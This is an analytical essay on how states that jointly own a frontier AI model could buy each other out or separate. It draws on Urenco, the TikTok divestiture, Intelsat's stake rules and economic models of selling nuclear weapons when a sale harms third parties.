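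Khan's theft supports their view, since he got the designs through his job. But the Dutch government was worried that private owners might not follow the Joint Committee's decisions. The Treaty of Almelo binds the three states but, as Dijsselbloem wrote in his letter, places no direct obligations on the company or its shareholders. The British and Dutch votes ensured that Urenco followed the committee's decisions. If private owners had held those votes and refused, the governments would have needed a law to compel them, which the bill that failed in 2016 was meant to provide. Separating ownership from access would have kept the designs from a buyer, but it wouldn't have made the buyer follow the committee's decisions.

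It doesn't restrain the founding states either. Britain doesn't need to acquire anyone's shares to carry out its military plan, because the treaties limit what companies and states without nuclear weapons may do with the technology but leave a nuclear-armed state like Britain mostly free.

The same design would suit part of a joint AI project. One organisation could hold the weights and the training code, while a second sold access to the model and paid its profits to shareholders. Because buyers of shares would never receive a copy of the weights, a state that wanted its money back could sell to almost anyone and would have five bidders instead of one. The separation would have to be stricter than Urenco's, because a thief who copies the weights needs only enough chips to run them, while someone who steals centrifuge drawings still has to build and run thousands of machines, which took Pakistan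 years. Some proposals would go further and split control of the weights between states.

But owners are unlikely to deadlock over profits alone. If A and B disagree over whether their armed forces may use the model, and A buys B's shares in the second organisation, A gains income but not permission to use the model. The dispute moves to the first organisation, which holds the weights and whose shares nobody could safely sell to an outsider.

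## TikTok's forced sale: software under a deadline and an export control

Unlike Urenco's owners, who could always decide not to sell, ByteDance, the Chinese company that created the video app TikTok, was required by a 2024 US law to give up the American side of the app by January 2025 or see the app banned. The sale closed a year late. By most accounts, ByteDance still owns the recommendation algorithm that made the app worth buying and licenses it to the new American venture.

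TikTok's algorithm chooses the short videos on each user's main page by learning from what that user has watched, followed and commented on. In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court noted that ByteDance owned the algorithm and that its engineers developed and maintained it in China. TikTok had about 170 million American users.

### The law and its date

American officials feared that Beijing could make ByteDance hand over data about its American users or secretly change what those users saw. In August 2020, President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell everything it used to run TikTok in the United States. ByteDance sued, and the court paused the case so that the next administration could negotiate. In 2021 and 2022, ByteDance offered a security agreement instead of a sale, but officials decided that it left too much risk.

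Congress then passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed on 24 April 2024. The Act made it illegal, after 270 days, to distribute, maintain or update TikTok in the United States unless the app underwent a "qualified divestiture". The president had to find that a foreign adversary no longer controlled the app and that its American operations had no remaining operational relationship with the former owner, "including any cooperation with respect to the operation of a content recommendation algorithm". A foreign stake below 20 per cent did not count as control.

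Companies such as Apple and Google, which supplied the app to Americans, faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user, or as much as $850 billion for 170 million users. The United States could therefore enforce the law without having to act in China.

TikTok argued in court that nobody could carry out such a sale in time, because new engineers would need years to learn the source code well enough to maintain it. The government did not dispute that a sale within 270 days was commercially infeasible. The Supreme Court still upheld the law on 17 January 2025, holding that preventing China from collecting Americans' data was enough to justify it. According to the government, ByteDance had refused to stop sending American users' data to China to train the algorithm. The court did not rule on whether concern about manipulated content would have justified the law by itself.

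### Five extensions

TikTok went dark in the United States on 18 January 2025. Within hours, President-elect Trump promised an extension, and the service came back.

The Act allowed one extension of at most 90 days, and only if the president certified that binding agreements for a sale were in place, but Trump granted five extensions. Tan, Reid and Doe (2026), in *Procedural Motions (1) for Leave to File Amended Petition*, list them as 75 days in January, 75 in April, 90 in June, 90 on 16 September and 120 on 25 September. Tan and Reid hold shares in TikTok's competitors, Doe is a former ByteDance employee using a pseudonym, and all three are suing to undo the sale. They say Trump never made the required certification. The last extension ran to 23 January 2026, according to Caixin Global (2026).

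Trump also told the Attorney General not to enforce the law. The Department of Justice told Apple in a letter that the company had broken no law by supplying TikTok, and gave up any claims against it. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, called this reasoning a radical theory of presidential power that let the president set aside Congress's decisions on foreign affairs.

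A deadline weakens a seller only to the extent that the seller expects it to be enforced. Suppose the American business is worth 100 to ByteDance if the app keeps running and nothing after a ban. If ByteDance is sure the ban will come, a buyer without competitors can buy the business for 1. If ByteDance thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the president will keep postponing the ban, refusing to sell is worth 80 to it, and the buyer must offer more than 80. By September 2025 ByteDance had seen three deadlines pass without a ban.

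### The other government's licence

In August 2020, the month of Trump's first orders, China added technology for personalised recommendations to the list of technologies that companies need a licence to export. Beijing could therefore stop ByteDance from handing over its algorithm even if ByteDance wanted to sell.

Beijing's public statements were vague, but it insisted that any agreement comply with Chinese law, according to CBS News' *TikTok finalizes deal to form new U.S. entity to avoid ban*. A White House official told CBS that both governments had signed off on the final deal, and Trump thanked President Xi for "ultimately, approving the Deal". The Chinese embassy in Washington would not confirm this and said only that China's position had been "consistent and clear", according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US lawmakers say TikTok joint venture deal needs scrutiny from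 Congress*.

A buyer can't easily overcome a veto of this kind by offering more money, because the money goes to the company and not the government. Suppose ByteDance would get 50 for its American business with the algorithm included, and nothing if the app is banned. ByteDance would gladly sell, but if Beijing values the technology it would lose at 60 and receives none of the price, it will refuse the licence and let the ban happen. Beijing loses much less if the original algorithm stays in China, so it is more likely to approve that kind of deal.

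The export control may be why ByteDance licensed the algorithm instead of selling it, but ByteDance also had its own reason to keep it. TikTok has more than a billion users worldwide, and ByteDance would have wanted to keep running the app outside the United States. A software seller can usually hand over a working copy and keep the original, so even a company with no government behind it would prefer to license.

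### What changed hands

On 25 September 2025 Trump announced a framework under which a new, mostly American-owned joint venture based in the United States would run the American app. He declared that the sale would count as a qualified divestiture once the parties signed the agreements to carry it out. They signed in December and closed the deal on 22 January 2026, a day before the last deadline.

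The American cloud company Oracle, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and MGX, an investment firm backed by Abu Dhabi, are the managing investors and hold 15 per cent each. ByteDance kept 19.9 per cent. DW reported that new investors, including those three, would hold 50 per cent and a second group 30.1 per cent. Axios' *Scoop* (2025), which drew on an internal memo, reported that nearly a third would go to affiliates of existing ByteDance investors. ByteDance and firms connected to its shareholders therefore own about half the venture. Those firms aren't Chinese, but many of them presumably profit when ByteDance does well.

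The table shows how the parties divided the business. It combines reports of the venture's announcement by CBS News and others with the TikTok chief executive's account in *TikTok CEO Updates U.S. Operations, Announces New Data Security Joint Venture* (Zhang and Xing, 2025).

| Part of the business | Who has it since January 2026 |
|---|---|
| Original algorithm | ByteDance, which reportedly licenses it to the joint venture |
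| Version that serves Americans | The joint venture retrains, tests and updates it on American users' data |
| American users' data | The joint venture, in Oracle's cloud |
| Decisions on removing content | The joint venture |
| Advertising, marketing and online shopping | American companies that ByteDance wholly owns |

Retraining means the venture adjusts the system ByteDance built, using the behaviour of American users. The venture gets a working system and some right to change it, but not necessarily the right to change everything, receive ByteDance's later improvements, or keep using the system if the licence ends. Those rights depend on the licence. In February, MacCarthy and Schonander's *Mandated TikTok Transparency is Needed to Protect US Users* (2026) was still calling for the venture to publish the licence terms.

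### What the deadline cost ByteDance

ByteDance disclosed few details of the sale. Çelebi (2026), in *Oracle and Silver Lake lead $14 billion rescue of TikTok US operations*, gives the price as $14 billion, as do Tan, Reid and Doe. The petitioners compare this price with analysts' estimates of $40 to $50 billion for TikTok's American operations and with a $20 billion bid from a group led by businessman Frank McCourt. They calculate that the price was 1.4 times annual sales, while YouTube is worth about eight times its sales.

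These comparisons probably exaggerate the discount. ByteDance kept a fifth of the venture and the advertising and shopping businesses, which bring in much of an app's income. Fortune (2026) expected ByteDance to keep earning meaningful revenue from the arrangement. If the estimates of $40 to $50 billion covered the whole American business, part of the apparent discount is the value of what ByteDance kept.

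The petitioners also allege that the White House told McCourt's team that the government, not ByteDance, would choose the buyer. If that is true, the price reflects a shortage of approved buyers as well as a shortage of time. A shortage of approved buyers would also have affected the price at Urenco.

The deadline got ByteDance to give up majority control of a business it had fought to keep since 2020. But Fortune thought the result looked much like a plan ByteDance had proposed years before. The main difference is that the earlier plan, a security agreement offered in 2021 and 2022, would have left ownership with ByteDance.

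### Whether the sale met the law's aim

The fullest official case that the sale ended ByteDance's control is the Office of Legal Counsel's *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026). In this July opinion, the Justice Department lawyers who advise the executive branch concluded that an older ban on TikTok on federal phones and computers no longer applied. With a 19.9 per cent stake in the venture, ByteDance can't outvote the American majority or undo its security rules. The venture retrains the algorithm on American data inside Oracle's cloud, bars ByteDance staff from directly retrieving that data, and pays outside experts to audit its security. On 10 August, Vought (2026) told federal agencies in *Rescission of M-23-13* that TikTok was allowed on government devices again.

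The opinion has two weaknesses as evidence. Its account of the safeguards comes from a letter by the venture's general counsel. It also takes the president's finding of a qualified divestiture as given, so it does not address whether licensing the algorithm is the kind of cooperation that the 2024 Act forbids.

Tan, Reid and Doe say that it plainly is. They say that TikTok's global chief executive, Shou Chew, sits on the venture's board, that the two companies approve new features together, and that the app stores still list a ByteDance subsidiary as the American app's publisher. They also allege that the venture's data scientists need help from ByteDance staff, including some in China, to search American data, and often send those staff the results. This could be true even if the general counsel's letter is accurate, because the letter rules out only direct access. No court has tested these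 claims. In June the Justice Department asked the appeals court to dismiss the case, arguing that the petitioners had sued too late and lacked standing (Foretek, 2026, *DOJ Says Timing, Lack Of Injury Doom TikTok Deal Challenge*).

MacCarthy and Schonander, who are not parties to the lawsuit, worry that the licence might forbid the venture from removing controls that ByteDance built into the algorithm to satisfy Chinese censors. Even if it doesn't, a slant could be embedded too deeply for retraining on American data to remove completely. They want outside researchers to be able to test the app.

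The sale probably does more to limit data collection than to end ByteDance's control of the algorithm. The Supreme Court upheld the law because of data collection, and the venture's safeguards limit it if they work as the venture describes them. But the Act rules out any cooperation on the algorithm, and the venture apparently needs ByteDance's permission to use it. Congress left the final judgement to the president, and the president who made it had also promised to save the app.

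### Two export offices and one shotgun clause

Like the TikTok law, a shotgun clause forces a sale by a deadline. The law made ByteDance the seller, but a shotgun clause lets the responding party choose whether to buy or sell. When the parties are states, an export office can take that choice away by blocking a transfer.

Suppose states A and B each own half of an AI project worth 100, and the weights are in A's data centres. If A's export office would refuse to let the weights leave the country, B is no better off than a state that isn't cleared to buy, and B has to sell even at a price of 1.

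B may also have a veto if its engineers wrote part of the training code and keep it under B's law. Suppose that without the other state's parts, the project is worth 40 to A and 20 to B. If both would refuse licences, A can name a price of 11 for B's half, as it could when the project depended only on A's parts, and end with 29. The two states then have 40 between them instead of 100. To recover the other 60, they would have to negotiate over licences, which the clause was meant to spare them. The likely outcome is a deal like TikTok's, in which each side keeps what it holds and licenses some of it to the other.

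Export licensing also complicates the time limit. A responder usually gets a month or two, which would be short for a sale that needs a licence, since nearly 21 months passed between the signing of the TikTok law and the sale. If the time limit is paused while a state considers a licence, that state can prolong the deadlock as long as it likes. If it isn't paused, the state can delay its decision until its partner's time runs out.

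The treaty could require both states to grant the licences when they sign it, before either knows who will be buying. It could also require a state that blocks a purchase to buy the other half itself at an independent valuer's price, as the matching rule for rejected buyers would. That would stop a state that only wants a bargain, but not one that cares more about the technology than the money, or one that also refuses to pay. A state can also change its export law after signing. China changed its own in 2020, when the pressure on TikTok began, and few governments would promise never to change theirs on security grounds.

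### Where TikTok is a poor guide

ByteDance was a private company, so the Chinese government could block its sale without losing the proceeds itself. In a joint AI project, a selling state that refuses the export licence also loses the sale price, which gives it more reason to agree than Beijing had. But a state may have wanted the model for its security from the start, whereas ByteDance was mainly running a business.

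The United States, which was not ByteDance's partner, could make TikTok's American business worthless by closing the market to it. A state that co-owns a model has no such power over a copy running on its partner's territory, unless it controls something the partner needs, such as chips. Without that power, a treaty deadline would be weaker than the one Trump postponed five times.

The TikTok sale differs most from a buyout of a frontier model in what the seller keeps. The US government objected to ByteDance running the recommendation algorithm for Americans, but Americans had little to fear from it choosing videos for people in other countries, so a deal could leave the original in China. A frontier model is dangerous wherever someone has the weights and enough compute, as the British tests on simulated company networks suggest. If A buys B out because it fears what B would do with the model,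 a licence that leaves B with the original does almost nothing to protect A. B could promise to delete its copy, but A would need a way to check.

Licensing could still work for states that have quarrelled over money or management but don't fear each other's use of the model. The state that trained the model could keep the original, and its former partner could retrain a copy for its own hospitals and tax offices. But the partner could retrain its copy as often as it liked and still not be sure what the other state had left inside. MacCarthy and Schonander describe this worry and also raise it about language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download and alter.

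## An economic model of selling nuclear weapons: when a sale harms those who do not buy

A state that sells its half of a frontier AI model may greatly fear the buyer, whereas ByteDance had no reason to fear the investors who bought its American business. A seller's fear of the buyer changes the price. Economists began working out how in the 1990s, partly because of Ukraine, which had inherited nuclear weapons that the great powers did not want anyone else to buy.

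### Ukraine's missiles

When the Soviet Union broke up, 176 of its intercontinental missiles were in Ukraine. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) cites an estimate that maintaining the arsenal would have cost Ukraine more than $5 billion a year. The United States and Russia had no use for the ageing weapons, but they feared that Ukraine might sell them, or the material inside, to countries in the Middle East. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons. In 1994 the United States promised it about $900 million, including $350 million for dismantling, and Russia reportedly cancelled about $900 million of debt.

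Two states thus paid Ukraine even though neither wanted to own its nuclear weapons. Jehiel and colleagues built a model in which a seller does best by collecting such payments. One seller has a single indivisible object. Each possible buyer places a value on the object and suffers a harm if someone else gets it, and the size of that harm depends on who gets it.

Companies also care which rival gets an asset. In 1992 the French food company BSN was fighting Italy's Agnelli group for control of the mineral-water company Perrier, and proposed handing it to the Swiss company Nestlé instead. *Strategic Nonparticipation* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1996) retells the story from The Economist, which explained that BSN's head feared the Agnellis more than Nestlé.

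In the nuclear model, the seller commits to a selling procedure, and the buyers then decide simultaneously whether to take part. The seller can't charge buyers who stay out or force them to take the object, but a sale to someone else can still harm them.

### How a seller profits from fear

Suppose the seller has one missile. State R values it at 50. States P and Q have no use for it, but if R got it, P would suffer a harm of 80 and Q a harm of 40.

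In an ordinary auction, a bidder who stays out gains and loses nothing. Here, P's payoff from staying out is 0 if the seller keeps the missile and −80 if R gets it. The seller can announce in advance that R will get the missile if P refuses to take part. P will then pay almost 80 to take part and keep the missile away from R.

The seller makes the same announcement to Q, which pays almost 40. The seller has now collected about 120 from two states that receive nothing, so it earns more by keeping the missile than by selling it to R for 50. P and Q end up as badly off as if R had bought the missile and they had paid nothing.

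A seller can also charge the states that do not buy when it does sell. Suppose R values the missile at 150 and would harm P by 30, while another state, T, values it at 20 and would harm P by 80. The seller sells to R for 150 and charges P another 50 for not selling to T.

Both results follow from one formula. Write vᵢ for buyer i's value, Hᵢ for the total harm that i's ownership would cause the other buyers, and wᵢ for the greatest harm that i itself could suffer. If everyone knows these figures, the most the seller can earn is

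Σ wᵢ + max(0, the largest vᵢ − Hᵢ).

With the first set of numbers, this is 80 + 40 + 0 = 120, because R's value of 50 is less than the 120 of harm it would cause. With the second, it is 80 + (150 − 30) = 200. The seller sells only if some buyer gains more than the others lose, so the missile ends up where it does the most good, or the least damage, for the whole group.

It is uncertain how well this explains Ukraine. Jehiel and colleagues claim only that the model "adds an economic element" to Ukraine's strategy. Upkeep of $5 billion a year gave Ukraine a reason to dismantle the weapons even without payment, and part of the American money covered the cost of dismantling them. In their other example, which is closer to a payment for not selling, China agreed not to sell two types of missile to Arab countries, and the United States lifted a year-old embargo on satellite exports to China.

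### Threats the seller would rather not carry out

The seller collects 120 only if P and Q both believe its threats. Suppose it can't commit to carrying them out. If P refuses to pay, the seller's best remaining offers are 50 from R and 40 from Q, so it sells to R, as P feared. If Q refuses, the seller would still rather take up to 80 from P than 50 from R, so it keeps the missile and Q is safe without paying.

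Each frightened state therefore has a reason to let another state pay. *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 2005) describes the same problem with two established firms and a newcomer bidding for a licence. Either established firm would pay to keep the newcomer out, but each would prefer the other to do it. An established firm that would otherwise win the licence does better by staying out of the auction and letting its rival pay.

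Hidden information causes another problem. Jehiel and colleagues consider two buyers, each of whom alone knows its own value for the object and the harm it would cause the other by owning it. Both figures lie between 0 and 1, with every amount equally likely. The seller earns the most by selling only to a buyer whose value is above 0.75, compared with 0.5 without harms, so the object goes unsold 56 per cent of the time instead of 25 per cent. Even a buyer with no chance of winning pays 0.375, and the seller can expect 1.11 in total, compared with 0.42 without harms.

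The seller sometimes sells when it shouldn't. A buyer who values the object at 0.8 gets it if the other buyer values it less, even if the first buyer's ownership would cause a harm of 0.9. A buyer's bid depends on its own gain, so the seller can't tell from the bid how much damage the buyer would do to others. Likewise, if a state plans to use a frontier model against its former partner, the partner can't tell that from the price named under a shotgun clause.

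### Destroying the object

Ukraine declined to sell its nuclear weapons and began to dismantle them. The 1996 model treats not selling a weapon and dismantling it as the same outcome, but *When and how to dismantle nuclear weapons* (Lu, 2006) separates the two, because a seller that keeps a weapon may frighten its neighbours as much as a buyer would.

Suppose a state's weapon is worth 10 to it and would cost 5 to destroy, and its neighbours suffer a total harm of 60 as long as the weapon exists. Because nobody else wants to buy it, the neighbours would pay nothing for a promise not to sell, but they would pay up to 60 to have it destroyed. If they pay the full 60, the owner nets 55 by destroying it, compared with 10 by keeping it. In general, if no buyer values the weapon enough, the owner should destroy it when the harm from keeping it is greater than its value to the owner plus the cost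 of destruction.

*Unifying Identity-Specific and Financial Externalities in Auction Design* (Lu 2007), the later version of the paper, applies this to North Korea. The more its neighbours fear the arsenal, the more North Korea can charge for giving it up. Lu suggests that this helps explain why North Korea tries to convince other countries that its weapons are very powerful. The paper also allows for buyers who care how much money the seller receives. South Korea might be glad to see the North better funded, because it would then need to give the North less support, while the United States might not want to strengthen it.

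If the object benefits states that don't own it, the seller can also threaten to destroy it. A state that would gain no matter who else had the object loses most if the seller destroys it, so destruction is the seller's strongest threat if that state refuses to pay.

### A shotgun clause between frightened owners

In the earlier example with equal harms, fear reduced what both owners ended with, but neither could profit from the other's fear. An owner can profit if the other has much more to fear. Suppose A and B each own half of an AI project. Joint ownership is worth 40 to each. Sole ownership would be worth 100 to A and 60 to B. B would suffer a harm of 150 if A held the model alone, and A would suffer a harm of 40 if B did.

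If A names a price p for a half share, B ends with p − 150 if it sells and 60 − p if it buys. These are equal when p is 105, which is half the sum of B's value and B's harm. Suppose A names 104. B buys and ends with −44, because selling would leave it with −46. A receives 104, suffers a harm of 40 and ends with 64. A therefore triggers the clause, and the joint total falls from 80 to 20.

B has paid 104 for half of a project that is worth only 60 to it as sole owner, because paying is slightly less bad than living beside A if A alone held the model. The price depends on B's fear, and A isn't hiding its valuation as the proposers in McAfee's model do. If the harm to B from A's sole ownership were between 60 and 100, A would gain nothing by triggering the clause. If the harm were below 60, A would trigger the clause to buy B's half cheaply, because the project is worth less to B alone. If the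 harm were 200, A could name a price of 129 and end with 89. A would therefore profit from seeming more dangerous than it is, as North Korea does in Lu's account.

Private partners tend to wait for each other to name a price, but here both states would rather go first. If B moves before A, it can name a price of 71. A then sells, because selling leaves it with 31 and buying would leave it with 29. B ends with −11, which is worse for it than leaving the project alone but much better than the −44 it can expect if A moves first.

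| What happens | A ends with | B ends with | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody triggers the clause | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| A names 104 and B buys | 64 | −44 | 20 |
| B moves first, names 71, and A sells | 31 | −11 | 20 |
| B can raise only 30, A names 31, and B sells | 69 | −119 | −50 |

The last row also limits B's funds, a constraint that weakened Ukraine in the fleet talks. B can't afford to buy, so the model goes to A, the owner whose possession does more harm. The project's combined value to the two states becomes negative, but A does better than in any other row.

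The clause applies only after a deadlock, which gives B some protection if the treaty defines a deadlock narrowly. But A has half the votes, so it can create a deadlock by rejecting all of B's proposals until the set period ends.

### Paying A to leave the clause alone

Triggering the clause gains A 24 and costs B 84, so both do better if B pays A between 24 and 84 to leave it alone. If B pays 30, for example, A ends with 70 instead of 64, B ends with 10 instead of −44, and the total stays at 80. Two owners who know each other's figures should be able to agree on a payment. Economists would expect a similar bargain over any harmful deal when the parties can bargain freely and enforce what they agree.

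The bargain works only if it is binding. If B can raise only 30 and pays it all to A, it has nothing left to buy with. A can then trigger the clause, name a price of 1 and take the whole project, ending with 129 including the 30. B would need an agreement that A can't break, or it could pay in yearly instalments out of income and stop if A triggers the clause.

Even if the payment works, B ends up with 10 instead of 40. A earns 30 from a right it never uses, much as the seller earned 120 by not selling its missile. B should foresee this before signing the treaty and either refuse such a clause or ask for something in return.

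With more than two states, side payments may not produce a stable agreement. Jehiel and Moldovanu examine what happens when any group can leave an agreement for a better one. Suppose a buyer values an object at 100, and its owning the object would harm the others by 60 in total. If the price is 50, the others can pay the seller 55 to keep the object. If the price is 70, the buyer gains only 30, and the others can pay it 35 to back out. A sale can survive both kinds of offer only if the price and the buyer's gain are each at least 60, so the buyer must value the object at 120 or more, twice the harm to the others.

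An agreement not to sell isn't stable either. If the frightened states pay the seller not to sell, they and the would-be buyers can do better by agreeing among themselves not to buy, with smaller payments to those who need persuading. But then the seller can tempt one of them to leave the agreement. This instability depends on states being able to leave an agreement without punishment. A treaty with heavy penalties for withdrawal would make payments more reliable, if the members could enforce the penalties.

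### A rule against triggering the clause

The treaty could instead let the responder veto the whole procedure. *Partnership Dissolution, Complementarity, and Investment Incentives* (Li and Wolfstetter, 2004) shows why company lawyers have a reason to consider such a veto even when neither partner fears the other. In its model, two partners work better together, but one may discover a profitable opportunity that it could also pursue alone.

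In one of Li and Wolfstetter's examples, the company can then be worth 9.5 under joint ownership and 7.5 to the partner with the opportunity. It would be worth only 1.4 to the other partner alone, so that partner will sell its half for 0.7. The first partner triggers the clause and ends with 6.8 instead of 4.8, but together the partners lose 2. Both partners expect this, so they invest about a fifth less at the start. In other cases they invest too much, to make a break-up unattractive. Li and Wolfstetter find that a right to veto may restore the efficient result.

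A veto would also protect B in the AI project. B could refuse A's price of 104, so each would keep its 40 and the total would stay at 80. But this would keep the project in joint ownership, which the owners may no longer be able to tolerate. Suppose the deadlock has stopped the project, so joint ownership is worth 0 to each. Sole ownership by B would then raise the total from 0 to 20. With a veto, the two could still agree on a price of 50, which would leave each with 10, but if they couldn't agree, they would stay at 0.

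If they never agree, the veto saves 60 when the project is still running and loses 20 when it has stopped, so a veto is better unless more than three in four deadlocks would stop the project. Larger harms would strengthen the case for a veto. Fershtman and Szabadi (2020), in *Efficient Resolution of Partnership Disputes*, study the general problem, in which a break-up may or may not be the best outcome, and work out which disputes partners can settle efficiently without outside money.

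Another rule, based on Lu's option, would delete the model if either owner triggered the clause. A and B would each end with 0 instead of 40, so neither would trigger it while the project was still useful to both. If sole ownership by either state would do more harm than good and the deadlock had made joint ownership worthless, they would lose nothing by deleting it. The rule is weak because one owner may need the model less than the other. If joint ownership is worth 5 to A and 40 to B, A can demand a payment for not triggering the clause, and B will be inclined to pay.

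### States with no vote

The sale can also harm states outside the venture. Suppose a third state, C, suffers a harm of 50 if either owner holds the model alone, because the other owner can no longer stop it from using the model against C. When B buys A's half, the total for the three states falls from 80 to −30. Neither owner's calculation includes C's loss, and the clause gives C no say.

A sale that benefits both owners can still do more harm to others than good to the owners. In *Resale Markets and the Assignment of Property Rights*, Jehiel and Moldovanu analyse owners who can sell and resell an object but can't bind themselves to future actions. In their model, the final result is equally good or bad for the group whoever starts with the object, and it may not be the best possible result.

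Jehiel and Moldovanu's 2005 survey gives an example with four firms. An innovation is worth 6.5 to firm 1, whose ownership harms nobody. It is worth 10.1 to firm 2, whose ownership harms firms 1 and 3 by 1 each and firm 4 by 2, so the total value to all four firms is 6.1. Firm 1 still sells to firm 2, because the two gain 2.6 between them. Firms 3 and 4 lose 3 and have no part in the agreement. If every firm could veto every transfer, the innovation would end up with firm 1.

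C could pay A not to trigger the clause, since A gains only 24 by triggering it and C would lose 50. But B would lose even more than C, so B and C may each wait for the other to pay. If C's loss were instead split among ten states that each lost 5, none of them would pay 25 alone, and they would have to pool the money before the treaty's deadline.

Proliferation spreads the harm further. Khan's theft from Urenco's Dutch subcontractor helped nuclear programmes in several countries, and the states affected by those programmes had no vote on Urenco's Joint Committee. Suppose thieves have a 10 per cent chance of stealing an AI model from its joint owners and a 30 per cent chance of stealing it from B alone, and that a theft would do 200 units of harm to C. Selling the model to B then raises C's expected harm by 40. A sale could instead lower the risk of theft, since a sole owner may have fewer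 sites and fewer people to guard.

In theory, a veto for everyone the sale might harm would protect those who do not buy, but for a model that can attack computer networks anywhere, that might include most of the world's governments. Urenco's owners failed to agree on a sale in three years, even though they had only three governments and two companies to satisfy. A venture that gave outsiders a veto would probably never sell, which would suit the outsiders but leave the owners in deadlock.

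### An object that can be copied

In the 1996 model there is one missile, and if P has it, R can't. Kodritsch (2011), in the lecture notes *Mechanism Design in the Presence of Externalities*, points out that the paper also assumes the harms are fixed, so no contract can reduce them, and that buyers suffer them whether or not they take part in the sale. Jehiel and colleagues further assume that the seller keeps its word and collects the payments it has announced. Model weights fit the assumption that buyers can be harmed without taking part, but not the assumption that there is a single object.

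If the supply is fixed, states that fear a sale to someone else can prevent it by buying all of the supply. In a version of the licence contest with two licences for sale, the two established firms can each buy one and shut the newcomer out. Buying a copy of an AI model does not reduce the supply, because the seller can make another.

P and Q may also pay less to prevent the sale of a file than of a missile. Together they would pay 120 to keep a missile from R, and they could watch the seller dismantle it. With a file, they may suspect that the seller will take their money and secretly sell R a copy. If they think the chance of this is 50 per cent, they will pay only 60. If they think it is above about 58 per cent, they will pay less than the 50 that R offers, so even an honest seller earns more by selling openly.

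The shotgun clause fails in a similar way. B paid 104 for A's half to avoid a harm of 150. If A secretly keeps a working copy, B suffers that harm anyway and ends with −194 instead of −44. If B expects this, buying no longer protects it, so B will sell at any price above 30, as it would if it had no money. A names a price of 31, and the total is −50 again.

Unlike the owners of a single missile, A and B could also separate by each leaving with a complete copy of the model. Suppose each still gets the model's full value but fears the other less because it has a copy too, so that the harm to B falls from 150 to 30 and the harm to A from 40 to 10. Together they would have 120, compared with 80 as joint owners, and neither would need to buy the other out. But C, which had no vote, would now face two states that could each use the model without the other's consent. If each causes C a harm of 50,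 C's total harm of 100 exceeds the 40 that the owners gain by separating, and the total for the three states is 20.

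## Intelsat: paying states out without selling the system

States that own satellites together can't each leave with a copy, as the owners of an AI model might. Members of Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global system of communications satellites, could take money instead. Every year Intelsat adjusted each member's stake to match its use of the system, and members whose stakes grew paid those whose stakes shrank. A state could also leave altogether and collect the book value of its stake, meaning cost less depreciation and debts, while Intelsat kept the satellites.

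### From an American system to a shared one

In 1962 the US Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to build a global satellite system with other countries. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Washington wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries then made an interim agreement, which took effect on 20 August 1964, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966).

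The negotiators estimated each country's future use of the system from its international telephone traffic and set its quota accordingly. They also counted very long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American estimate because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes. New members would reduce everyone's quota, but the agreement limited how much they could take, so the American share could never fall below 50.5 per cent.

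The other countries accepted this because the interim agreement promised new negotiations, which they expected to enter with better technology and a stronger bargaining position. The definitive treaty came into force on 12 February 1973. Its text is in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981). The financial rules are in the companion Operating Agreement, whose English text is part of the Republic of Cyprus' law *Ο περί της Συμφωνίας Λειτουργίας Αναφορικά με το Διεθνή Οργανισμό Τηλεπικοινωνιών* (1998).

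| | Interim agreement, from 1964 | Definitive treaty, from 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40%, however much it used the system |
| Votes needed for important decisions | The United States plus 12.5% from others, or plus 8.5% on some matters after 60 days | Two-thirds of the votes, from at least four governors, or all governors but three |
| Who could block a decision alone | The United States | Nobody |

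The governors in the last column sat on Intelsat's board, and each represented one large member or a group of smaller ones. With 40 per cent of the votes, the United States could stop the others from reaching two-thirds. But a proposal also passed, regardless of voting weight, if all but three governors supported it, so the United States needed three other governors on its side to block anything. Two equal owners who each hold a veto cannot break a deadlock this way.

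### How the stakes moved

Until 1973 Intelsat's members owned the satellites directly, in undivided shares. The definitive treaty then made Intelsat the owner of everything and gave each member a financial interest equal to its percentage share of the organisation's book value.

From then on, each member's percentage followed its actual use. Intelsat calculated the average daily charges each member owed over the previous six months. If all members together owed $1 million a day and one owed $30,000, that member's share was 3 per cent. Intelsat recalculated the shares every 1 March and whenever a member joined or left. Every member held at least 0.05 per cent, even if it did not use the system.

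To value the whole, Intelsat took the original cost of its assets and subtracted depreciation and debts. It then added any return on capital it still owed members, or subtracted any it had overpaid. The board set the rate of return close to the cost of borrowing on world markets, with an allowance for risk.

Suppose the satellites and other assets cost $1,000 million, depreciation so far is $400 million, and Intelsat owes $100 million, so the book value is $500 million. Member M used 5 per cent of the system last year and 3 per cent this year. The table is based on a return of 8 per cent and a plan to spend $200 million of the members' money on new satellites.

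| | At 5% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|
| M's financial interest | $25m | $15m |
| M's yearly return on capital | $2m | $1.2m |
| M's contribution to the new satellites | $10m | $6m |

M receives the $10 million difference in cash from the members whose shares rose. If Intelsat had fallen $20 million behind on the return it owed, the book value would be $520 million and M would receive $10.4 million.

The price looks low if the satellites could fetch more than $500 million, but M has already had part of its money back. M put in $45 million, which was 5 per cent of the members' $900 million (the other $100 million was borrowed). Intelsat set its charges high enough to cover depreciation and repaid that money to members every year, so M has received 5 per cent of $400 million, or $20 million. The remaining $25 million equals the book value of its stake.

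Book value was also close to a fair price because Intelsat's owners were its main users. A private owner might raise charges, earn more and ask a higher price for its stake. Intelsat's members would mostly have been paying any higher charges to themselves, since a member with 5 per cent of the use also received 5 per cent of the profit.

### What a leaver received and lost

Any member could leave Intelsat on three months' notice. Within three months of its departure, the board had to tell it what its stake was worth, using the same calculation as at the yearly resets. Siemens and Areva needed an outside expert and two years to value a departing partner's stake.

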